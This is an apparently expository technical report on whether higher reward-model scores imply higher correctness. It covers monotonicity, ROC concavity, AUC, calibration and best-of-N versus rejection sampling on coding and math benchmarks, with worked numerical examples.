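# Whether higher reward-model scores mean more correct answers, and how to test it on coding and math benchmarks

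## What the assumption says and who relies on it

A language model asked the same question several times will usually give different answers, some right and some wrong. Many systems therefore sample a batch of answers, score each one with a second model called a reward model, and either keep the highest-scoring answer or send only the top few on for a proper check. The reward model is learned, and it scores answers using little compute but makes errors. Selecting by its scores works in general only if, for a given question, a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. This condition is called monotonicity.

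Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) studied a typical case in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*. They used coding problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from programming contests. A small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, wrote 512 programs for each problem, and a reward model, CodeScaler-8B, scored them without running them. The researchers then ran the programs and counted one as correct only if it passed all of the problem's hidden tests. By the paper's estimate, scoring 42,496 programs (83 problems' worth) took two to three hours on one GPU, or about a fifth of a second per program. Testing took 20 to 30 seconds of CPU time per program, or roughly three to four hours per problem. Anyone who could test only some of the 512 programs would start with the ones that scored highest.

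In standard terms, the prompt is the problem to be solved, and the generator is the model that writes the programs. The checker is the procedure that determines whether an answer is correct. For code it runs hidden tests, and for math it compares the answer with the published one. The correctness label is the checker's result, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N, which means sampling N answers and returning the one with the highest score without running the checker.

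Now fix one prompt and one generator. Among all the answers the generator might give, some share of those with score r are correct. Dughmi and colleagues write this success rate as a function h(r), the probability that an answer with score r is correct. Their assumption is that h never falls as the score rises:

h(r₁) ≤ h(r₂) whenever r₁ ≤ r₂.

The assumption allows some wrong answers to outscore correct ones, and most of the top-scoring answers may still be wrong. It applies to each prompt separately, so a score of 5 might go with near-certain success on an easy problem and near-certain failure on a hard one. The chance of being correct also need not rise with the score, so a reward model that gave every answer the same score would satisfy the assumption but be useless for choosing among answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a result close to that extreme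 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The generator's base success rate, the share of its answers that were correct before any selection, was 0.209. Choosing among 32 answers with a perfect grader raised accuracy to 0.772, while choosing with a score based only on formatting gave 0.213.

The function h also depends on the generator. A different generator, or the same one at a different sampling temperature, will produce a different mix of right and wrong answers at each score, so h can change even if the reward model stays the same.

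Many systems rely on this assumption. OpenAI's o1-ioi competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It sampled many programs and chose which to submit using a hand-engineered procedure that included a learned scoring function. It placed in the 49th percentile, as El-Kishky, Shu and colleagues report in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* describes GenCluster, which generates many programs, clusters them by behaviour and ranks them to choose a limited number to submit. It reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to choose among an agent's repeated attempts at repairing real software, which raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by Qwen3-Coder-Max from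 67.0% to 74.6%. Some of these systems combine scores with tests, but each relies on monotonicity whenever it prefers an answer because its score is higher.

### How reward models are made

Whether the assumption is plausible depends partly on what the reward model learned from.

Outcome models are trained on correctness labels. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) described the method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a generator on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model to predict the label. This second model outputs a probability that the solution is correct. They called it a verifier, and many papers still use that name for what this report calls a reward model. Some labels are wrong because a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

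Process models score each step of a solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and released 800,000 labels covering 75,000 solutions. Labelling at that scale is expensive, so later groups automated it. One common method continues the solution several times from a given step and counts how often the continuations reach the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations per step. Under their "hard" rule, a step counted as correct if at least one of the eight reached the right answer. They found the labels noisy, since a continuation can recover from a mistake or introduce a new one, so they kept only the examples where a language model acting as judge agreed about the location of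 the error, which was about 40% of the data. As the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, labels made from continuations still depend on the final answer.

A process model scores each step of an answer, but choosing between answers requires a single score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, treating the product as the probability that every step is right. Dughmi and colleagues scored their mathematics answers with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and used the score of the last step. The two rules can rank the same answers differently. Monotonicity is therefore a property of the final score, which depends on the rule, so a result obtained with one rule does not carry over to the other.

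A preference model is trained to predict which of two answers a rater will pick. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, sets the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B equal to σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the model's score for an answer and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a single answer's score means nothing in isolation.

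A reward model trained on people's ratings of general quality is not trained directly to track correctness, but it may do so to the extent that people notice errors and mark answers down for them. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving reward models pairs of answers from the same generator, one correct and one wrong. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the models preferred the correct answer 63% to 79% of the time. On MBPP-Plus, a set of short Python tasks, the best model reached 74%, but Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 49% and internLM2-7B-Reward 44%, both below the 50% expected by chance. The task has not become trivial since then. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports 63.8 for its 8-billion-parameter model on the correctness part of the same benchmark.

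A reward model can learn from pairs without using human preferences as labels. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained their model on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, like a preference model, but the labels didn't come from human judgment. In each pair, the preferred program had passed all the tests for a problem, and the other had either failed at least one or been written for a different problem. CodeScaler is therefore a model of correctness trained on pairs. Because the two programs in a pair are compared on the same problem, its training target is close to what selection needs, although its scores are not probabilities.

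### Monotone scores and calibrated scores

Suppose a reward model gives the answers to one prompt three different scores, 2, 5 and 9, and the success rates at those scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The scores are monotone because the success rate rises with the score. Calibration is the stronger property that a score, read as a probability, equals the actual rate of correctness, or h(r) = r. These scores are not probabilities, and dividing them by ten would not calibrate them, because answers scored 0.9 would be correct 40% of the time. Calibrated scores here would be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4.

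The difference does not matter for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. If scores of 2, 5 and 9 become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, it still picks the same answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that ranking with process reward models needs only relative order, and that a transformation that preserves this order can still ruin calibration. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues the same for preference models, where it is enough to learn the reward "up to a monotonic transformation".

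Exchanging the last two success rates gives rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 for scores of 2, 5 and 9. The score still tends to be higher for correct answers. If equal numbers of answers have each score, a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 0.61, counting ties as half. This probability is called the AUC, a standard measure of separation, and would be 0.5 by chance. But the success rate is no longer monotonic in the score, so there is no longer a case for taking the highest score. Best-of-N will choose answers that score 9, which have a 30% chance of being correct, over answers that score 5, which have a 40% chance.

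Calibration matters when someone uses the size of a score as well as its rank. Park and colleagues use process-model scores to decide how many answers to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is log(1 − C)/log(1 − p), rounded up. With p = 0.4 and a target of 95%, six attempts are needed. If the model estimated p at 0.9 instead, the formula would give two attempts, and the real chance of at least one success would be 64%. Park and colleagues found that even leading process models overestimated the chance of success, particularly for weaker generators and on harder problems unlike the training data. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) begin with the same criticism in *Distributional Process Reward Models*.

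Magnitudes also matter in reinforcement learning, because the score is the training signal. Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that improved best-of-N selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Their AUCs differed by 0.095, and one had three times the calibration error of the other. Despite the similar best-of-N results, training went smoothly with the model that did better on AUC and calibration but became unstable and collapsed with the other.

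Calibration on a single prompt implies monotonicity on that prompt, since h(r) = r increases with r. But researchers nearly always have to measure calibration over a pool of many prompts, and when a score is calibrated over the pool, higher-scored answers can still be less likely to be correct on some of those prompts.

### From early warnings to a stated assumption

When Cobbe and colleagues let a 6-billion-parameter verifier choose among more and more GSM8K solutions, accuracy rose until there were about 400 per problem and then began to decline. They attributed this to wrong solutions that fool the verifier, which a large enough search turns up. If h never fell on any problem, a real decline could not occur, because extra samples can only raise the top score and a higher-scoring answer would never be less likely to be correct. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically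 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and selected answers with the small ones. As selection increased, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants and d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n) measures how far selection has moved the output from what the generator normally produces. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose its form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at up to 60,000.

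These early results come from models of the GPT-3 generation, and Gao and colleagues measured a gold model's score rather than correctness. Later experiments do not all agree on when adding more candidates stops helping. In an experiment with 1,860 solutions per MATH problem, Lightman and colleagues found that the advantage of a process model built on GPT-4 over majority voting widened as the number of solutions grew. In *V-STaR* (2024), by contrast, an outcome model gained nothing on GSM8K from more than four candidates. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses the gold-model design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

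Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-N depends on scores only through their ranks, and that it can get worse with more samples only if the success rate falls somewhere along the ranking. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) traces such a decline to wrong answers that come to dominate the highest scores. Dughmi and colleagues (2026) state monotonicity as a numbered assumption that must hold for each prompt separately. They assume nothing else about the reward model, not even calibration, and derive a guarantee on the computation needed to find a correct answer. They then test the assumption on coding and mathematics problems, both over each benchmark as a whole and prompt by prompt. Such a test checks whether h ever falls as the score rises for a particular generator, reward model and prompt, and at which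 scores.

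## Conditions equivalent to monotonicity and weaker than it

Papers rarely plot h(r) for a single prompt. They more often report an ROC curve, an AUC, the average scores of right and wrong answers, or a correlation between score and correctness. An exact ROC curve for one prompt shows whether h ever falls. The other three measures don't, because a reward model can do well on all of them even when its top-scoring answers are correct less often than its mid-scoring ones.

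### From success rates to score densities

Take one prompt whose base success rate p lies strictly between 0 and 1, and separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. Let f₁(r) be the density of scores among the correct answers and f₀(r) the density among the wrong answers. If the reward model gives only a few distinct scores, f₁(r) is simply the share of correct answers that have score r, and f₀(r) is the same share for wrong answers. Bayes' rule then gives the success rate:

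h(r) = p·f₁(r) / [p·f₁(r) + (1 − p)·f₀(r)].

The formula is easier to read as odds, the chance of being correct divided by the chance of being wrong:

h(r)/(1 − h(r)) = [p/(1 − p)] × [f₁(r)/f₀(r)].

The factor p/(1 − p) is the same at every score, so the odds change with the score only through the likelihood ratio, L(r) = f₁(r)/f₀(r). Since the odds increase with the probability, h is nondecreasing if and only if L is. At any score where L(r) = 1, the success rate equals p.

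In the earlier example, the scores 2, 5 and 9 have success rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, with equal numbers of answers at each score, so the base success rate is 0.267. Of the correct answers, 12.5% score 2, 37.5% score 5 and 50% score 9. For the wrong answers, the shares are 40.9%, 31.8% and 27.3%. Dividing the correct share by the wrong share at each score gives likelihood ratios of 0.31, 1.18 and 1.83, which rise with the score, as the success rates do.

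Monotonicity does not depend on the fraction of answers that are correct, because p drops out of the comparison. Suppose someone builds a test set for this prompt by drawing 100 correct and 100 wrong answers at random. This changes every value of h, because the base success rate is now 0.5, but it does not change L, so h is still monotone if it was before.

### The slope of the ROC curve

Each point on a prompt's ROC curve corresponds to a threshold t, where we accept every answer that scores at least t. The horizontal axis shows the share of wrong answers accepted, and the vertical axis shows the share of correct answers accepted. If t is above every score, we accept no answers, which gives the point (0, 0). As t decreases, the curve moves up and to the right until it reaches (1, 1).

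Lowering the threshold from t by a small amount d admits approximately a further fraction f₁(t)·d of the correct answers and f₀(t)·d of the wrong ones. The curve's slope at that point is therefore f₁(t)/f₀(t), which is L(t). High scores lie at the left end of the curve, so if L never falls as the score rises, the slope never increases from left to right and the curve is concave. Conversely, if the curve is concave, neither L nor h ever falls as the score rises.

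With a few distinct scores, the curve has one straight segment for each score. The slope of each segment is the likelihood ratio for that score (*Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model*, 2013). In the example just given, the curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.27, 0.50) and (0.59, 0.88) to (1, 1), with slopes of 1.83, 1.18 and 0.31.

Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, proved that the three statements (concave curve, non-decreasing likelihood ratio, non-decreasing success rate) are equivalent for both continuous and discrete scores. They remark that the importance of concavity was well known, but that they knew of no earlier rigorous treatment. Mösching and Dümbgen (2020), in *Estimation of a Likelihood Ratio Ordered Family of Distributions*, proved the link between concavity and the likelihood ratio for any two distributions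 of scores, including mixtures of continuous and discrete ones. Machine-learning papers typically call concave curves "convex", and medical papers call them "proper".

Medical statisticians have argued about this for decades, since doctors also act on scores. Gneiting and Vogel quote Pesce and colleagues, who wrote that using a score directly when its ROC curve is not concave "must be considered irrational". When the curve is not concave, h falls somewhere as the score rises, and a rule that accepts the higher scores there and rejects the lower ones accepts the worse group of cases.

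### Success rate by rank

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the condition can also be stated in terms of rank. For an answer with a given score, let u be the share of the generator's answers to the prompt that score no higher. An answer at u = 0.99 is at the bottom of the top 1%. Gui and colleagues write Q(u) for the success rate of answers at rank u. A higher score means a higher u, so Q takes the same values as h in the same order. Therefore, Q never decreases if and only if h never decreases.

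In practice, the ranks come from a finite pool. A tester draws K answers to the prompt, sorts them by score, notes which are correct, and repeats this many times to find the success rate at each rank. If h never falls as the score rises, the success rate never falls as rank rises, for any K, because each answer scores at least as high as the one ranked below it. The converse requires large pools. With K = 2, the higher-ranked answer is correct at least as often as the lower-ranked one whenever the AUC is at least 0.5, even if h falls over part of the score range. As K grows, each rank covers a narrower band of scores, so a fall in h shows up as a fall in the success rate by rank.

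### Weaker conditions, in order

If monotonicity holds, the ROC curve is concave and never dips below the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). This means that, at every threshold, the share of correct answers accepted is at least as large as the share of wrong answers accepted. Statisticians then say that the scores of correct answers are stochastically larger. This weaker condition in turn implies that the area under the curve (AUC), which papers usually report, is at least 0.5.

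If one distribution of scores is stochastically larger than another, its mean is also at least as high, and this remains true after any rescaling of the scores that preserves their order.

None of these implications can be reversed. In the previous section, swapping two success rates gave 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 at scores of 2, 5 and 9, which breaks monotonicity. The scores of correct answers are still stochastically larger than those of wrong answers. A threshold of 5 accepts 87.5% of the correct answers and 59.1% of the wrong ones, and a threshold of 9 accepts 37.5% and 31.8%.

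Mösching and Dümbgen prove that monotonicity holds exactly when the scores of correct answers are stochastically larger than those of wrong answers within every range of scores, not just over the whole scale. The swapped example fails this condition among answers that score 5 or 9, where 43% of the correct ones score 9, compared with 54% of the wrong ones. The overall comparison doesn't show this because so many wrong answers have low scores.

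A higher mean score for correct answers than for wrong ones is the weakest evidence, and it neither implies nor follows from an AUC of at least 0.5. Suppose every wrong answer scores 1, while 60% of the correct answers score 0 and 40% score 10. The correct answers have a mean of 4, but a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one only 40% of the time, so the AUC is 0.4.

As the previous section noted, extra samples cannot lower best-of-N accuracy under monotonicity. The condition that correct scores are stochastically larger is weaker than monotonicity but stronger than an AUC of at least 0.5. It allows accuracy to decline as N grows, but never below the base success rate. This is because best-of-N is more likely to select an answer the higher it scores, so correct answers are selected at least in proportion to their frequency. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed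 that the gain from taking the better of two answers depends only on the base success rate and the AUC.

| Condition, for one prompt | ROC curve | What follows for best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| The success rate never falls as the score rises | Concave | More samples never lower accuracy |
| Correct scores are stochastically larger | On or above the diagonal | Accuracy may decline, but not below a random pick |
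| AUC is at least 0.5 | Area of at least one half | The better of two is no worse than a random pick |
| Correct answers have a higher mean score | No fixed shape | No guarantee for any N above 1 |

### A score with an AUC of 0.60 that fails

Suppose a reward model sorts the answers to a prompt into three equally common score levels, with success rates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so one third of all answers are correct. The shares of correct and wrong answers at each level, and their ratios, are as follows.

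| Score level | Success rate | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Top | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half. The correct answer scores strictly higher with probability 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.3 × (0.45 + 0.20) = 0.465, and the two tie with probability 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.27. The AUC is therefore 0.465 + 0.135 = 0.60, so the score separates correct answers from wrong ones to some extent. If the levels are 1, 2 and 3, the correct answers also have the higher mean score, 2.2 against 1.9.

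Even so, an answer at the top level is half as likely to be correct as one at the middle level. The first segment of the ROC curve runs from (0, 0) to (0.35, 0.30), which is below the diagonal. So this score also fails the condition that correct answers have stochastically larger scores than incorrect ones, a condition the swapped example met.

With one sample, best-of-N accuracy is the base success rate, 0.333. With two, the higher score is at the top level with probability 5/9, the middle level with probability 3/9 and the low level with probability 1/9, so accuracy is (5 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1)/9 = 0.378. With three samples the probabilities are 19/27, 7/27 and 1/27, and accuracy falls to 0.370. By six samples it is 0.326, lower than choosing at random, and it tends to 0.30 as N grows, because a large enough batch nearly always contains a top-level answer. *When Many Answers Are Valid,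 Voting Fails* (2026) gives the general formula for scores with a fixed number of levels and reaches the same conclusion, that AUC alone cannot predict how best-of-N accuracy will change as samples are added.

A test at only N = 2 would have shown an improvement of more than four percentage points. An AUC above 0.5 guarantees an improvement at N = 2, but accuracy at large N depends on the slope of the ROC curve at its left end, where the highest scores are.

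The same example shows how small pools hide a violation. In pools of two, the higher-ranked answer is correct 37.8% of the time and the lower-ranked one 28.9%, so the success rate appears to rise with rank. In pools of three, the rates from lowest to highest rank are 23.7%, 39.3% and 37.0%, so the success rate visibly falls at the top rank.

A much higher AUC would not rule out this kind of failure. Imagine a prompt where half the answers are correct. The reward model gives its highest scores to a group of wrong answers making up 1% of the total, and ranks every correct answer above the remaining wrong ones. The AUC is 0.98, which is "very strong" on the scale proposed by Gneiting and Vogel. Best-of-N accuracy rises to 93% at N = 6, falls to 37% at N = 100, and tends to zero as N grows.

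### Why rescaling the scores changes nothing

Suppose every score r is replaced with T(r), where T is strictly increasing, meaning that higher scores always become higher new scores. Answers that shared a score still share one, and the groups stay in the same order. The success rate at T(r) is the old h(r), so it falls between the same groups of answers as before, if it falls anywhere. The ROC curve also stays the same, a property that *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) lists among the basic facts about such curves.

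This covers most of the adjustments that people make to reward-model scores. A sigmoid, the σ of the Bradley–Terry formula, is strictly increasing. Temperature scaling, a common method of calibration, divides the raw score by a positive constant first. If the raw scores in the three-level example were −1, 1 and 3, a sigmoid would turn them into 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95. Dividing by 2 beforehand would give 0.38, 0.62 and 0.82. The numbers look less overconfident, but top-level answers are still correct 30% of the time and middle-level answers 60%. Neither operation can create monotonicity or repair its absence. (This temperature has nothing to do with the generator's sampling temperature.)

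The rescaling can differ from one prompt to the next. Adding 100 to every score on one problem and nothing on another preserves monotonicity on both. But it changes how scores compare across problems, so it can change any statistic that pools those scores.

Some adjustments that look like rescaling can change how answers are ranked. With a process model, taking the logarithm of the product of the step scores preserves the order of the answers. Taking the geometric mean instead can change it, because that divides the logarithm by the number of steps, which varies between answers. A penalty for long answers can also change the order, because answers differ in length. Rounding can tie answers that had different scores, since a sigmoid in 32-bit arithmetic returns exactly 1 for every raw score above about 17.

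Ties can also help. Merging the middle and top levels of the three-level example produces a level with a success rate of 0.45. The success rates are then monotone (0.1 and 0.45), and best-of-N with random tie-breaking tends to 0.45 instead of 0.30. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* shows that merging two neighbouring levels that are out of order is also the maximum-likelihood correction if the true ratios are assumed never to fall. Gneiting and Vogel describe the general procedure, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which keeps merging out-of-order neighbours until none remain. This bridges every dent in the ROC curve with a straight line. The algorithm needs correctness labels to determine which levels to merge, because no formula applied to the scores alone could identify them.

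Unlike the other conditions, the higher-mean condition depends on the scale of the scores. In the three-level example with scores of 1, 2 and 3, correct answers had the higher mean. Changing the top score from 3 to 10 leaves the ranking, the AUC and every best-of-N result the same, but the means become 4.30 for correct answers and 4.35 for wrong ones.

### Why a positive correlation is not enough

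A positive correlation between score and correctness is equivalent to the higher-mean condition, so it is no better evidence that h generally rises. If m₁ and m₀ are the mean scores of correct and wrong answers, the covariance between the score and the 0-or-1 label is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀). The correlation is therefore positive exactly when correct answers have the higher mean. In the three-level example, the correlation is 0.17. A rank correlation is positive exactly when the AUC is above 0.5, so it is no more conclusive.

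Two reward models can have the same correlation with correctness even if only one of them is monotone. For a given base success rate, the correlation depends only on the means and variances of the scores of correct answers and of wrong answers. Mösching and Dümbgen compare a pair of normal distributions that have unequal variances with a pair of gamma distributions, which are skewed and take only positive values, with the same means and variances. Only the gamma pair has a concave ROC curve. If each pair were a reward model's scores for wrong and correct answers, only the model with gamma scores would be monotone.

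Gui and colleagues tested much stronger correlations by simulation. They drew each answer's true quality from a bounded range and added a random error to get its score. They set the correlation between score and quality at six values from 0.5 to 0.95 and drew 20,000 pools of 512 answers for each setting. With normally distributed errors, the average quality of the top-scoring answer never fell as batch size increased. With distributions that produce extreme errors more often (Student's t with six degrees of freedom or fewer), it rose and then fell at all six correlations, including 0.95. The fall was later and smaller at higher correlations.

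Papers sometimes base claims about selection on average scores alone. *UniScale* (2026), which studies how to choose a model and a sampling budget for each query, reports verifier scores for 105,840 answers to 210 questions. Correct answers averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and wrong answers averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.29. The paper concludes that the score is a stable signal for ranking and selection. The gap is large, and the conclusion may well be right for that verifier, but the means do not show whether an answer scoring 0.99 is more likely to be correct than one scoring 0.95. This matters because the correct answers cluster near 1.0, so best-of-N will usually choose an answer in that range. The figures also combine all the questions, so part of the gap could come from easy questions on which every answer, right or wrong, scores high.

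## What selection methods gain from monotone scores

A monotone score helps in different ways, depending on whether anyone checks the answer before using it. Best-of-N returns its top-scoring answer unchecked, and monotonicity guarantees that its accuracy never falls as N grows. With a checker, a system can keep searching until an answer passes, so the result is always correct, and monotonicity limits how much compute the search needs.

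### Best-of-N accuracy as a weighted average

An answer at rank u wins a batch of N if the other N − 1 answers all rank below it, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N answers could be the winner, so the winner's rank has density N·u^(N−1). The accuracy of best-of-N, A(N), is therefore an average of Q(u), the success rate at rank u, with that density as the weight:

A(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

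With N = 1, the weight is the same at every rank, and A(1) is the base success rate. As N grows, the weight moves towards the top ranks. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of the generator's answers 47% of the time. If Q never falls as rank rises, moving weight to higher ranks cannot lower the average, so extra samples never reduce the success rate.

Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N, also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can still make training arbitrarily slow if its scores barely differ.

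When there are only a few score levels, the integral becomes a sum. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives it in a form equivalent to

A(N) = Σ [R(b)^N − R(b−1)^N] · h(b),

where the sum runs over the levels b, and R(b) is the share of answers at level b or lower. The bracket is the probability that the best answer in the batch is at level b. The previous section's failing example had three equally common levels with success rates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, for which the formula gives

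A(N) = 0.3 + 0.3·(2/3)^N − 0.5·(1/3)^N.

### The effect of one more sample

A new answer changes the outcome only if it outranks the best one so far. The winner then jumps from the old rank to the new one, and the expected accuracy changes by whatever rises and falls in Q lie between them. The jump passes rank u if the first N answers are all below u and the new one is above it, which has probability u^N·(1 − u). Gui and colleagues add this up over all the changes in Q:

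A(N+1) − A(N) = ∫ u^N·(1 − u) dQ(u).

In the three-level example, Q rises by 0.5 at u = 1/3 and falls by 0.3 at u = 2/3. Adding a second sample moves the winner past each point with probability 2/9, so accuracy improves by (0.5 − 0.3) × 2/9, or 4.4 percentage points. Adding a third moves the winner past the rise with probability 2/27 and past the fall with probability 4/27, so accuracy drops by 0.7 percentage points.

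The factor u^N·(1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N + 1). The benefit of a hundredth sample therefore depends mostly on how Q changes around the 99th percentile.

Gui and colleagues use this formula to prove that A(N) cannot change direction more often than Q does. If it changes direction equally often, its rises and falls come in the same order as those of Q. When Q rises to a single peak and then falls, A(N) also has at most one peak, so the best N is the first at which one more sample brings no improvement. The proof adapts an old argument for Descartes' rule of signs, which limits the number of positive roots of a polynomial by counting sign changes in its coefficients. The result also holds for accuracy averaged over many prompts, with Q as the average curve.

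A finite-pool version of this result holds exactly for sampled data. Suppose a tester has K labelled answers and computes best-of-N accuracy for every N up to K by drawing from them without replacement. If accuracy falls at any point as N grows, the success rate in that pool must also fall somewhere as score rank rises, though that fall may be noise.

### Why a rising curve is weak evidence

The converse does not hold, because accuracy can rise with every added sample even when the score is not monotone. Suppose the same three success rates are ordered 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 from the lowest score level to the highest. The score is not monotone, because answers at the middle level are correct less often than answers at the low level. Accuracy still rises from 33.3% with one sample to 40.0% with two and 45.9% with three, and it continues towards 60%. At every N, the large rise from the middle level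 to the high level outweighs the smaller fall from the low level to the middle.

Gui and colleagues prove that if the last change in Q, toward the top of the ranking, is a fall, accuracy must eventually decline as N grows. The decline may start far beyond any N that anyone has tried. They also show that any change to Q within the top fraction δ of answers changes A(N) by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. If a reward model goes wrong only in the top 0.1% of answers, best-of-32 accuracy falls by at most 3.2 percentage points, but accuracy at N = 1,000 could fall by up to 63 points.

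### Two samples and very many

Dorner and colleagues express best-of-N accuracy through the ROC curve. Let T(F) be the curve's height at F, and p the base success rate as before. A random answer fails to reach the corresponding threshold with probability

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)),

and the accuracy is

A(N) = 1 − (1 − p)·N·∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF.

The term after the minus sign is the probability that the winner is wrong. Any of the N answers may be wrong, and a wrong answer wins if the other N − 1 all score below it. For a perfect reward model, T(F) is 1 everywhere, and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^N, the probability that at least one of the N answers is correct.

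The case N = 2 is simple enough to work out directly. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the choice between them makes no difference. With probability 2p(1 − p) there is one of each, and the probability of picking the right one is then the AUC. Compared with a single sample, the gain is

A(2) − A(1) = p(1 − p)(2·AUC − 1).

The gain from a second sample depends heavily on the base success rate. With an AUC of 0.9, a second sample raises accuracy by 20 percentage points on a prompt where half the answers are correct, but by only 1.6 points where 2% are correct.

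As N grows without limit, accuracy tends to the success rate of the very highest-scoring answers. If the ROC curve starts at the origin with slope L, Dorner and colleagues show that the limit is

pL / (pL + 1 − p).

On a prompt where 10% of answers are correct, a slope of 9 gives a limit of 50%, and a slope of 81 gives a limit of 90%. If a nonzero fraction of the correct answers scores higher than every wrong one, the curve starts with a vertical step and the limit is 100%.

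Because the AUC does not determine that slope, results at small N are a poor guide to results at large N. Dorner and colleagues show that for any reward model whose accuracy tends to something below 100% as N grows, and any largest N tested, there is another reward model with almost identical accuracy up to that N whose accuracy then tends to zero, and another whose accuracy tends to 100%. If scores are monotone, accuracy cannot fall to zero in this way, but it could still stop improving, approach 100%, or level off anywhere in between.

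A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 1,000 answers to one GSM8K problem, and several language models rated them from 0 to 10. Best-of-N accuracy was nearly the same with each rater up to N = 3 and then diverged. The accuracies closely matched those predicted from each rater's ROC curve.

### Rejection sampling against best-of-N

Rejection sampling fixes a score threshold in advance, then draws answers one at a time and returns the first that reaches it. If a fraction q of all answers reach the threshold, this takes 1/q draws on average. The method's accuracy is the threshold's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws.

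If sampling until an answer's score passes a threshold takes N draws on average, the threshold accepts the top 1/N of answers. Best-of-N returns an answer below that threshold whenever all N of its answers fall below it. The probability of this is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is 25% for N = 2 and 35% for N = 10. If the chance of being correct never falls as the score rises, these lower-scoring answers are no more likely to be correct than those above the threshold, and usually less likely.

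In the earlier monotone example, the scores 2, 5 and 9 were equally common and had success rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Best-of-3 is right 36.3% of the time. Sampling until an answer scores 9 also takes three draws on average, but is right 40% of the time.

Both methods approach the same accuracy as the number of draws grows. Dorner and colleagues ran them on GSM8K and on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. They allowed rejection sampling at most 25 draws per problem and counted the problem as wrong if no answer reached the threshold. Rejection sampling was more accurate when both methods used few draws, and the gap closed as they used more.

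Without monotonicity, best-of-N can beat waiting for a top-level answer. In the failing three-level example, waiting for a top-level answer takes three draws on average and succeeds 30% of the time, while best-of-3 succeeds 37% of the time. A lower threshold that also accepts the middle level takes 1.5 draws on average and succeeds 45% of the time, which is better than best-of-N at any N. But finding that threshold requires correctness labels.

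Rejection sampling also takes a random number of draws and is harder to run in parallel. Its threshold has to suit the prompt, since a score that one answer in ten reaches on an easy problem may be unreachable on a hard one. Best-of-N needs no threshold because it compares answers only with others to the same prompt.

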